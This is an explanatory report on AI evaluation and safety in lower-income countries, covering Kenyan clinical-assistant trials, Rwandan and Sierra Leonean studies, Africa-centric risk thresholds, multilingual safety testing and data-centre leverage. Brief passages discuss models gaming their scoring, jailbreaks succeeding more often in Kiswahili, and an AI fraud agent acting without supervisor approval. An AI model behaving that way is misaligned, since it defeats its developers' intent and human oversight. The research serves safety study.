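MLCommons, an industry group, is also researching how to extend its AILuminate safety benchmark to more languages and cultures. The Frontier Model Forum cites the New Delhi commitments of February 2026 in its guidance on multilingual testing. The large laboratories have expanded the number of languages their models support, as Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing* acknowledges, though customer demand could also explain that.

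The best-documented change is the extra training stage on Indian-language text that NVIDIA added for Nemotron 3.5 Super. But NVIDIA hasn't said that a poor score on an Indian benchmark was the reason.

Samiksha's data could affect training more directly. Bhat and colleagues gave two AI judges examples of how Indian raters had scored similar answers. With these examples, the judge built on Sarvam's model ranked GPT-5 sixth instead of first, closer to the human scores. A developer could use such a judge to reward answers during post-training, and the model would gradually learn what those raters liked. The developer would first have to choose between copying the raters' single-answer scores and copying their side-by-side choices. The scores would probably favour shorter and plainer answers than GPT-5's, while the side-by-side choices might favour answers much like GPT-5's current ones.

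## Do trials in clinics and schools change the products?

Trials in lower-income countries have changed the applications built around AI models, but there is no public evidence that they have changed a frontier model. The best-documented case is a clinical assistant in Nairobi, which its owner redesigned several times while staff were using it.

Tests such as Samiksha measure how good a model's answers are, but they can't show whether anyone acts on those answers or benefits from them. They also usually give the model a complete, carefully written question, unlike staff in a busy clinic. In Kenya, clinical officers provide most primary care after three years of training and a supervised internship. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes one in Nairobi whose team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

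She works for Penda Health, a private network of clinics that added an assistant called AI Consult to its medical records system in February 2024. In the first version, an officer pressed a button and OpenAI's GPT-4o commented on the notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found that the model had invented or misread something in 50. It expanded "FGC", which the staff use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also treated a blood-oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Testing the model on an ordinary medical exam would probably not have exposed either mistake.

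The doctors judged that 115 responses, or 7.8%, contained potentially harmful advice, and officers followed 67 of these at least in part. Penda's own audit of 100 responses had found none harmful. If the true rate was 7.8%, an audit of that size would find no cases only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. A later check found that many of the most serious cases were matters of judgement, often because the model had failed to challenge an officer's mistake. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

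### The 2025 study

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a joint study by Penda and OpenAI, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues tested a second version that checked the notes automatically. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave 57 clinicians access to the tool, a randomly chosen half at each of 15 clinics, while 49 worked without it. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits in one group where the paper lists 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.

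A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues report how much the error rate fell and how many visits it took to prevent one error, and the rates themselves follow from those two figures. For diagnosis, the tool prevented one error in every 18.1 visits, a relative reduction of 16%:

1 ÷ 18.1 = 5.5 percentage points

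5.5 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 35% of visits with an error before the reduction

The table gives the results from March onwards, after a month in which staff got used to the tool.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

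These are large improvements for such a cheap tool, but the doctors judged notes rather than patients. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, so some of the gain may be better record-keeping. Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

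Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and about 60% didn't answer. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' own reports may also be a poor measure. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had been hoping for those medicines.

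The median visit also lasted longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes), a serious problem for a clinic with a full waiting room.

### How Penda redesigned the alerts

The first version had reached only about 60% of visits because clinicians had to stop and ask for advice. The second ran in the background and showed a green tick, a yellow bell clinicians could ignore, or a red pop-up they had to acknowledge. Penda's earliest design had only the red pop-ups. Penda staff added the yellow bell for less serious problems, and the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

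Timing was harder to get right. Penda considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to change. So the team decided to run the check whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes. During testing, they found a loop in which dismissing one red alert triggered a check of the next, unfinished section, which produced another red alert.

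Some alerts also called for steps that made little sense at Penda, such as taking every child's blood pressure. The team rewrote the instructions to the model and relaxed the threshold for missing details in a patient's history. When many clinics used the tool at once, responses arrived too late to be useful, so engineers reworked the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda had also chosen GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because speed mattered more in this setting than a slight improvement in the answers.

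At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then began coaching staff and showing them how they compared with colleagues, and the share fell to 20%. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month and 13% lower afterwards, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Coaching and redesign happened too close together to separate their effects, but the model was GPT-4o throughout, so a better model can't explain the improvement.

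### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter trial, which a mostly different team ran at all 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis and death, affected 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

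After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group. The adjustment matters because some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585.

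The trial found no significant benefit to patients, but it could have missed a small one. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was planned with enough patients to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. One of the researchers told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Doctors again rated the notes and treatment plans better with AI Consult. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, though that comparison was not part of the original plan. Visits lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay in the earlier study may be avoidable. This trial also added no incentives to use the tool, and many officers in the comparison group had probably used an earlier version, which could have narrowed the difference between the groups.

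Results from Penda may not apply to ordinary clinics. Penda has had electronic records since 2017, and it has its own laboratories, pharmacies and regular audits. An earlier, simpler reminder system and other quality work had already raised its adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Agweyu and colleagues argue that this left less room for improvement, so the tool might do more good in a weaker clinic. That is possible, but a warning to order a blood test is useless where there is no laboratory, and the tool needs a connection to OpenAI's servers. Only trials in weaker clinics can settle whether it helps more there. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) reports an early evaluation of a different tool at two public facilities in Kenya.

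Neither Penda study tested how a model copes when a patient mixes Swahili and English, because AI Consult read only what the officer typed.

### Health workers in Rwanda and pupils in Sierra Leone

Language was more central in Rwanda. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, asked 101 community health workers to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical cases, and collected 5,609 usable questions. Experts then took a sample of about 500 questions and compared answers from five AI models with those from Rwandan doctors and nurses.

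Google's Gemini 2 averaged 4.49 out of 5 and GPT-4o averaged 4.48. In English, Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the doctors. Scores fell by only 0.15 points when the models worked in Kinyarwanda, although Meditron, a specialised medical model, produced nothing usable. The Kinyarwanda answers also used about 30% more tokens for a similar number of words, which is another example of the token tax.

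This study compared written answers and was not a trial with patients. The models' long, structured answers did well partly because the clinicians' shorter ones left things out. Nobody knows whether a health worker would have followed the longer advice correctly. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes a follow-up that will use recorded consultations between health workers and patients, which should be closer to everyday speech.

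Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a positive result from an experiment with 1,763 pupils at 12 government-supported secondary schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the 48 classes used Gemini's Guided Learning, a tutoring mode that asks questions instead of giving answers, in about half their mathematics lessons. Pupils worked in pairs, and teachers planned the lessons.

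Scores in those classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range, 0.027 to 0.488, includes effects too small to matter. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of schooling. Their estimate is so high for eight weeks because they assume that pupils in poorer countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

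Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in a pupil's starting score, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would gain only about 0.06, compared with 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of working in pairs on a tablet or computer. Some pupils also missed a test. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,637 pupils at the end and 1,423 with results from both rounds.

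### Who protects the people in the trials?

Companies could be tempted to test products where patients have little power to complain and regulators are weak. The Kenyan studies went through ethical review. For the 2025 study, Penda and OpenAI had approval from Amref Health Africa's ethics committee, Kenya's health ministry, the country's Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County, as well as a national research licence. But patients had agreed only to Penda's general consent form. The ethics committee did not require their consent to this particular study because Penda was introducing the tool anyway and the researchers used routine data without names.

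OpenAI paid for that study and helped to analyse it, which was a conflict of interest. The randomised trial had better safeguards. Patients gave written consent after learning that an AI tool might be involved, and an independent board could recommend stopping the trial. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

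The 2025 study raises the hardest ethical question because AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, so that researchers could count the alerts they would have seen. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after one of these visits. The tool had produced several red alerts that might have prevented the death, but the clinician couldn't see them. An infant in the AI group also died after the tool had recommended oxygen. This happened early in the study, when red alerts were not reliably visible. The usual defence of such a design, which would apply equally in London or Boston, is that nobody yet knew whether the alerts did more good than harm, and that the comparison group received Penda's normal care.

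Kenya's regulation of the product itself was weaker. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Agweyu and colleagues point out in their safety review that companies and clinics have little reason to monitor such tools after release unless the law requires it. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who was not involved in the research, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active."

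In Sierra Leone, a national ethics committee and the education ministry approved the school trial, and parents, teachers and pupils agreed to take part. Rwanda's ethics committee exempted the question-and-answer study from review. The health workers there received smartphones and travel costs but no pay for their time, although their questions became a dataset that AI developers can use.

There is also a good case for testing in these countries. Doctors found safety concerns in 37% of the notes that Penda's officers had written before consulting the first version of the tool, so ordinary care was far from safe. Penda's chief medical officer started the project himself, and the company chose OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered help. Without trials in Nairobi, its clinics would have to rely on evidence from American hospitals, and that evidence wouldn't have revealed the problem with oxygen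 readings.

### What changed afterwards

Penda used what it learned to change its alerts, its instructions to the model and its staff training. OpenAI advised on the tool's development, but it hasn't reported changing GPT-4o or a later model as a result. It concluded in its announcement that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor", so it had little reason to change its models. AI Consult also works with any general-purpose model, so Penda can benefit from a better model without having influenced it.

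Google's response was similar. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, announced a training guide for teachers, a handbook for running similar trials, and plans for more trials. He acknowledged that weaker pupils had gained less but named no change to Gemini to address this. Google did replace Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial, but that was a general update.

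The work has had more effect on published benchmarks than on products. The Rwandan questions form one new benchmark, and some of the Penda trial's researchers helped to build another from Kenyan cases, described in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. Neither came from the trial's results, and there is no sign yet that a frontier developer has trained a model differently because of either benchmark. In the 2025 study, a developer's earlier benchmark work influenced the research instead, since OpenAI selected the doctors through a process it had used for HealthBench, its own health benchmark.

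In January 2026, months before the randomised result came out, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda, according to The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty organisation. The next month, the foundation and two partners committed another $60 million to evaluating health AI in low- and middle-income countries.

The Penda trial could still influence a model through its data. Agweyu and colleagues plan to publish the anonymised notes, the model's advice and the patients' outcomes, with doctors' scores for 2,000 cases, within a year of the trial's publication. A developer could use these to train a model to recognise Kenyan abbreviations and recommend drugs that a Nairobi clinic stocks. Penda already achieves some of this by putting local guidelines in its instructions to the model, so the developer would first need a reason to think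 training would work better.

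## Do severe AI risks look different in poorer countries?

AI systems probably fail in much the same ways everywhere, but the same failure can do far more damage in a country with unreliable power, few doctors and a small economy. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest argument so far for testing frontier models with those conditions in mind. Five of the nine researchers belong to ILINA, an AI safety programme in Nairobi.

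Ireri and colleagues start from what they call the portability gap. A model that passes a safety test in one setting may be unsafe in another, because the people who wrote the test assumed things that aren't true there. AI Consult's mistake about blood-oxygen readings in Nairobi was a mild example. They worry more about infrastructure. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization puts the number needed for universal coverage at 4.45. Fewer people are there to notice a model's mistake, and one failing service can more easily bring down others.

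Risk can be divided into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do harm) and exposure (where the two meet). The World Health Organization's malaria campaign of the 1950s and 1960s illustrates the difference. The disease was the same everywhere and the campaign's methods were much the same, but it succeeded in many regions and failed in Africa, where health systems were weaker and malaria affected very large areas. Most frontier tests measure only the hazard, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, which hardly depends on the country.

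The harm must meet two more criteria, amplification and suddenness. Amplification means the harm would not have reached a critical level without frontier AI. Suddenness means it arrives too fast for people and governments to cope, so 1,000 deaths spread over a decade would not count.

Ireri and colleagues did not test any models or report any case in which a frontier model passed the usual tests and then caused a disaster in Africa. The portability gap is well documented for small failures but is still a prediction for severe ones.

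### How large is a severe loss?

Ireri and colleagues call a harm critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people over months, or hundreds within weeks, or if it costs a country 5% of its GDP. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people, but its economic threshold is "hundreds of billions of dollars". California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets much lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The table compares the economic thresholds using the paper's GDP figures and treats "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion, the lowest amount it could mean.

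| | Kenya | São Tomé and Príncipe | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $130 billion | $822 million | $3.6 trillion |
| 5% of GDP | $6.5 billion | $41 million | $180 billion |
| $1 billion as a share of GDP | 0.8% | 122% | 0.03% |
| $200 billion as a share of GDP | 154% | 243 times GDP | 5.6% |

A loss of $200 billion is more than Kenya produces in a year and a half, so a purely economic disaster confined to Kenya could hardly reach OpenAI's threshold. Britain could cover the same loss by drawing on its reserves and borrowing.

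California's $1 billion limit is stricter than the 5% rule for Kenya and for any other country with a GDP above $20 billion. (The two aren't fully comparable, because California's limit covers only property and the 5% rule covers any economic loss.) In an economy larger than $4 trillion, 5% is more than $200 billion, so the rule would be laxer than OpenAI's threshold. A developer could avoid both problems by using whichever figure is lowest.

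The companies have changed their wording since the versions cited by Ireri and colleagues, who quote Anthropic's 2023 policy. That policy referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The new wording could be worse for small countries, because the collapse of Kenya's economy would not obviously destabilise the world economy.

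OpenAI has kept its high threshold and added a lower one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the older framework, which has the high threshold, was under revision, though OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The lower threshold would cover more African disasters, but OpenAI adopted it partly to comply with a law in California, a rich American state.

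A lower figure would not change much by itself, because developers mostly test for particular capabilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and don't add up losses country by country. A lower figure would matter if it led developers to consider threats they now leave out, but finding those threats takes a separate method.

### Tracing a failure through a payment network

Threat modelling means working out in advance how a harm could happen. Ireri and colleagues match existing techniques to conditions common in Africa.

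| Local condition | Suggested technique |
|---|---|
| Little money | Compare with similar past events, and plan for several possible futures |
| Few people online | Trace indirect routes, such as AI-written incitement that reaches people by radio |
| Few technical experts | Combine AI specialists' estimates with those of local health and infrastructure experts |
| Weak government | System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) |
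| Armed conflict | Combine several techniques and include local grievances |

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, so it can find dangers in a system whose parts all work as intended. Suppose most people in a country with a $20 billion economy pay by phone, and the payment network's operator uses an AI agent to stop fraud. The agent needs a supervisor's approval to freeze more than 10,000 accounts at once. If no supervisor answers within ten minutes, it may go ahead, because a real thief could empty the accounts by then.

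An analyst starts with the outcome to prevent, in this case many people being unable to buy food, fuel or medicine. She then maps who controls what: the agent reads the payment data and sends freeze orders, the supervisor can overrule the agent, and the central bank can order a restart. For each order, she asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it late or leave it in force too long.

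Then she looks for causes. A power cut shuts down the phone masts in one region. When they restart, thousands of delayed payments arrive together and look like an automated attack. The agent asks for approval, but the power cut has also disconnected the supervisor's office, and ten minutes later the agent freezes the accounts.

A test in a stable environment could easily miss this. Say the agent raises a false alarm of this size on 2% of days and the supervisor is unreachable on 5%. If the two problems were unrelated, they would coincide on

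0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or one day in 1,000. If every false alarm comes from a power cut that also disconnects the supervisor, they coincide on one day in 50, which is 20 times as often. Ireri and colleagues recommend designs that stay safe when no human answers. In this case the agent could allow small payments and block only large ones until the supervisor is back.

The flaw is serious but would probably not count as a severe AI risk under their own criteria. In any country, 5% of annual GDP equals about 18 days of output, so a freeze that stopped half the economy would have to last more than five weeks to cause that much loss. An ordinary fraud filter might have made the same mistake, in which case frontier AI would not have amplified the harm. An attacker who used a frontier model to keep breaking into the network for weeks would be more likely to qualify.

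Current tests could miss some models capable of that kind of attack. OpenAI's governance framework ranks models partly by whether they can attack "reasonably hardened targets" and, at the top tier, hardened critical systems. But a weaker model could break into a payment network that runs outdated software. This gap matters more for cheaper models with fewer protections than for Astra, which OpenAI already places at its highest level of cyber risk and guards accordingly. A developer could check for this by also running its hacking tests against a copy of a poorly defended network.

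### Is there an African form of misalignment?

A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers intended, so the danger comes from the model itself rather than from people misusing it or relying on it too much. Ireri and colleagues looked for a form of misalignment specific to Africa and concluded that there probably isn't one. Africa is more likely to expose failures that could happen anywhere.

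One argument that severe AI risks have the same causes everywhere rests on how models are trained. The algorithm that adjusts a model's weights works the same way in Lagos as in London, so a model that has learned to exploit loopholes in its scoring will do so in both. Model designs are the same too. Data does differ, since African languages and circumstances are rare in most training sets. On this view, though, African data is part of a single human range, so any new misbehaviour comes from a weakness the model already had. For example, a model might refuse to help design a toxic agent when asked in English, but comply in a language that its safety training barely covered. A strained health system would then make the consequences worse.

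The step about data is the weakest. If all human data belongs to one range by definition, any failure it reveals must count as universal, and Ireri and colleagues offer no experiment that could have shown otherwise. Still, the conclusion gives developers a better reason to care than a uniquely African danger would. If a failure in Hausa reveals a weakness in the whole model, a company has reason to fix it even with few Hausa-speaking customers.

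### Should "safety" include everyday harms?

Many African researchers want a much wider agenda. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) covers election deepfakes, surveillance, job losses, dependence on foreign companies and environmental damage. Only 26.8% of the African states it assessed showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. It proposes an African AI safety institute, an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, a yearly African Union forum, public education, and policies that put the rights of the most vulnerable first. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) suggests creating a regional task force rather than waiting for each country to build its own capacity.

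*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks, such as deception or help with weapons, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses a system and on whom. For example, a credit-scoring program may shut informal workers out of loans, or a welfare system may allow no appeal. A model used in either system could still pass every frontier test. Orembo also cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that machine translations turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". She argues that transparency reports and voluntary commitments work only where courts, regulators and the press can act on them.

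One reply is that a definition this broad makes it easier to neglect the worst outcomes. A team that had to address biological weapons, biased loans and electricity use would probably spend most of its time on whichever problem had drawn the most recent complaints. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the most serious risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with lesser harms elsewhere. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping its policy narrow.

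That is a good reason to keep separate lists, with separate staff and budgets, but not to leave the everyday list empty. African researchers also don't fall into two clear camps on this. Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and Jonathan Shock worked on both the broad agenda of 2025 and the 2026 paper, whose suddenness criterion excludes most of Orembo's examples.

### Who can run the tests?

The obvious candidate is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in Cape Town. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, run it with funding from Canadian and British public bodies. Five of the nine researchers behind the 2026 paper list the hub as an affiliation. However, the Global Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a major current project on AI-related harms to women and girls, which is closer to Orembo's concerns than to catastrophic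 risk.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which fifteen organisations launched in February 2026, also focuses on everyday use. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists its five initial projects: multilingual benchmarks, gender-related harms, government purchasing, evaluation methods, and health tools. Two members, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, have experience from Samiksha. At the launch, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said the hard part would be extending careful, community-led testing to thousands of languages.

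Money is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, at least for tests that only send questions to a model. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project using 50 million output tokens at $10 per million could cost $6,000 a month, but those figures work out to $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. Running the largest open-weight models on your own machines is far more expensive, at $40,000 to $300,000 or more for used equipment. To save money, Ireri and colleagues suggest using small models for easy cases and applying for computing grants from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

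Such grants would leave an evaluator dependent on the company whose model it is testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African teams often supplied the data, language skills and tasks, while outsiders controlled the computing and access to models. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control those resources had at most partial independence.

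### Kenya's part in joint testing

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated institute in Africa in 2025, although Adan and colleagues refer to one in Kenya.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The participating institutes produced more than 6,000 translations of about 700 English prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore's institute ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, and people at the participating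 institutes judged the answers.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. They also produced more nonsense than in better-resourced languages. Results in Mandarin and Japanese were also worse than in English, which fits the view that African languages expose a general weakness.

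One model gave acceptable answers more than 80% of the time and the other more than 60%, so the choice of model may matter to a user at least as much as the choice of language. All these figures are rough, because the institutes used a single run per language and few people checked each answer. Both models are also far less capable than today's frontier models.

Kenya had a larger role in the next exercise, on AI agents, which followed UK AI Security Institute tests with the same network in November 2024 and February 2025. Its staff wrote new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and judged material in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the work, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and most of the other members are rich, so poverty alone doesn't explain why Kenya apparently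 ran none.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) praises the Kiswahili material but warns that the agent tests did not cover jailbreaks or harmful content, so they can't show that a model is safe in Kiswahili generally. AI judges also disagreed with human judges most in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu.

No frontier developer has announced that it uses the 5% threshold or the rest of the method that Ireri and colleagues propose. Vij and colleagues' report includes advice for developers, but no company has publicly said that it changed a model because of the report. The closest thing to adoption is the two New Delhi commitments of February 2026. Leading companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to work on multilingual evaluation, but neither commitment requires them to find out how their models behave during a power cut.

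## What leverage do data centres, data workers and open models give?

Data centres give lower-income countries more leverage over advanced AI than data workers or open models do. But Malaysia, the clearest example, has so far used that leverage mainly to help the United States enforce its export controls.

In 2023, Abungu and colleagues argued that data centres, data workers and open models could each give developing countries leverage. They were worried about AI that outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks, carries out its own plans and pursues goals that conflict with human values. Each argument depends on how companies build such systems, and for each they suggested measures a government could take.

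| Claim: some Global South countries could | Premise | What their governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| Host the computers that train highly capable AI | Training still needs huge computing sites, and companies will train far from home | Require reports of large training runs, make operators check their customers, inspect sites |
| Supply the human feedback that shapes it | Developers still depend on human ratings and buy many of them in these countries | Raise minimum wages, require psychological support, tax labelling companies |
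| Be home to people who adapt open-weight models into riskier ones | Leading developers keep releasing strong models | Require risk assessments, monitoring and sometimes approval before release |

A fourth claim, about international rules, concerns diplomacy.

### Where the large sites are

In 2023 it was unclear whether a leading company would train a model far from home. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in the US, in Iowa. Abungu and colleagues argued that distance matters little for training because a training run, unlike a chatbot, doesn't need to exchange data constantly with users. Fortune (2025) links the data-centre boom in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, to this reduced need to be near users. Streaming and share trading had needed sites close to users, but large language models brought in companies that didn't.

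Chinese companies seem to have proved the argument right, although Abungu and colleagues had expected the data centres' tenants to be American. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (Irish Times, 2025) cites two people with direct knowledge who said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asia. The companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran, which was legal at the time.

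At least one site in Johor is large enough to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the campus has computing power equal to 584,000 H100 chips, about 143 times Sarvam AI's allocation in India. If a well-run job achieves 40% of the chips' top speed, the whole campus could perform

584,000 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.3 × 10^20 operations a second

and reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about five days.

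A single tenant may not be able to use the whole campus at once. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that operators can divide a site between users or run many jobs side by side. Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips at Nusajaya. BeBeez, an Italian news site, reports that DayOne has worked with the American company Oracle to serve ByteDance, so ByteDance may be one of the users.

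| Site | Who runs it | Power | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne, based in Singapore | 473 MW | Unknown |
| Jamnagar, India | Reliance, for Meta | 168 MW in the first phase | Not announced |
| Visakhapatnam, India | Google | 1,000 MW planned | Partly to serve users in India |
| New Carlisle, United States | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | Not announced |

The Indian sites are newer. *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Indian company Reliance will build and run the Jamnagar site and lease it to Meta. Google started building at Visakhapatnam in April and expects to open the first phase by the end of 2028, according to *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ* (Deshmukh, 2026), a blog post that relays an interview in India's Business Standard. Google hopes the site will reduce delays for AI applications in India,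 which suggests the site will be used at least partly to run finished models.

There is much less evidence for Brazil. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2021 count that gave Brazil and India together 4% of the world's data centres, but most data centres are far too small to train the most capable models. They took 10 megawatts as the minimum for training such models in 2023, and New Carlisle has about a hundred times that. In its overview of 99 large AI data centres, Epoch AI names two foreign sites, both in Malaysia.

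### What a host government can inspect or refuse

A government has the most control over computers it pays for. Abungu and colleagues suggest that India could require anyone who trains a large model on a public supercomputer to report the run, and to pause it if the model shows dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment. India could attach the same conditions to the GPUs it subsidises. With a threshold as high as California's, the conditions would rarely apply for now, because the largest model so far from Sarvam, an Indian company, took less than 1% of that much computing.

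The New York Times reported in November 2026 that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had no plans to investigate, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He said "I cannot see what law" would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres.

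Malaysia's government is considering a law that would require anyone planning a data centre to disclose who will operate it, where it will be and how many GPUs it will bring in. This is close to what Abungu and colleagues recommended, although Malaysia's aim is to stop companies from re-exporting restricted chips. As described so far, the law wouldn't require anyone to disclose what they train on the GPUs.

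On 24 November the US government blacklisted Speedmatrix, its Singapore parent Megaspeed and five related companies. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia's trade ministry promptly had data-centre operators told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. Malaysia can therefore get operators to turn away a tenant quickly, even without the new law. But the US government chose these companies, and it did so over the diversion of chips, not over the safety of any model.

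Inspection is harder. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that the government wants to use electricity consumption to catch smugglers, and warns that chips vary in how much power they draw and that the plan lacks physical audits. Epoch AI's estimates show how rough such a check would be. Large AI sites typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity because some chips are idle or under maintenance. If someone secretly removed a fifth of the chips and the rest ran at 80%, the site would use

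0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

of its capacity, which would look normal. An electricity meter also can't distinguish reliably between training a dangerous model and answering customers' questions. For that, an inspector would need the operator's records or the tenant's cooperation.

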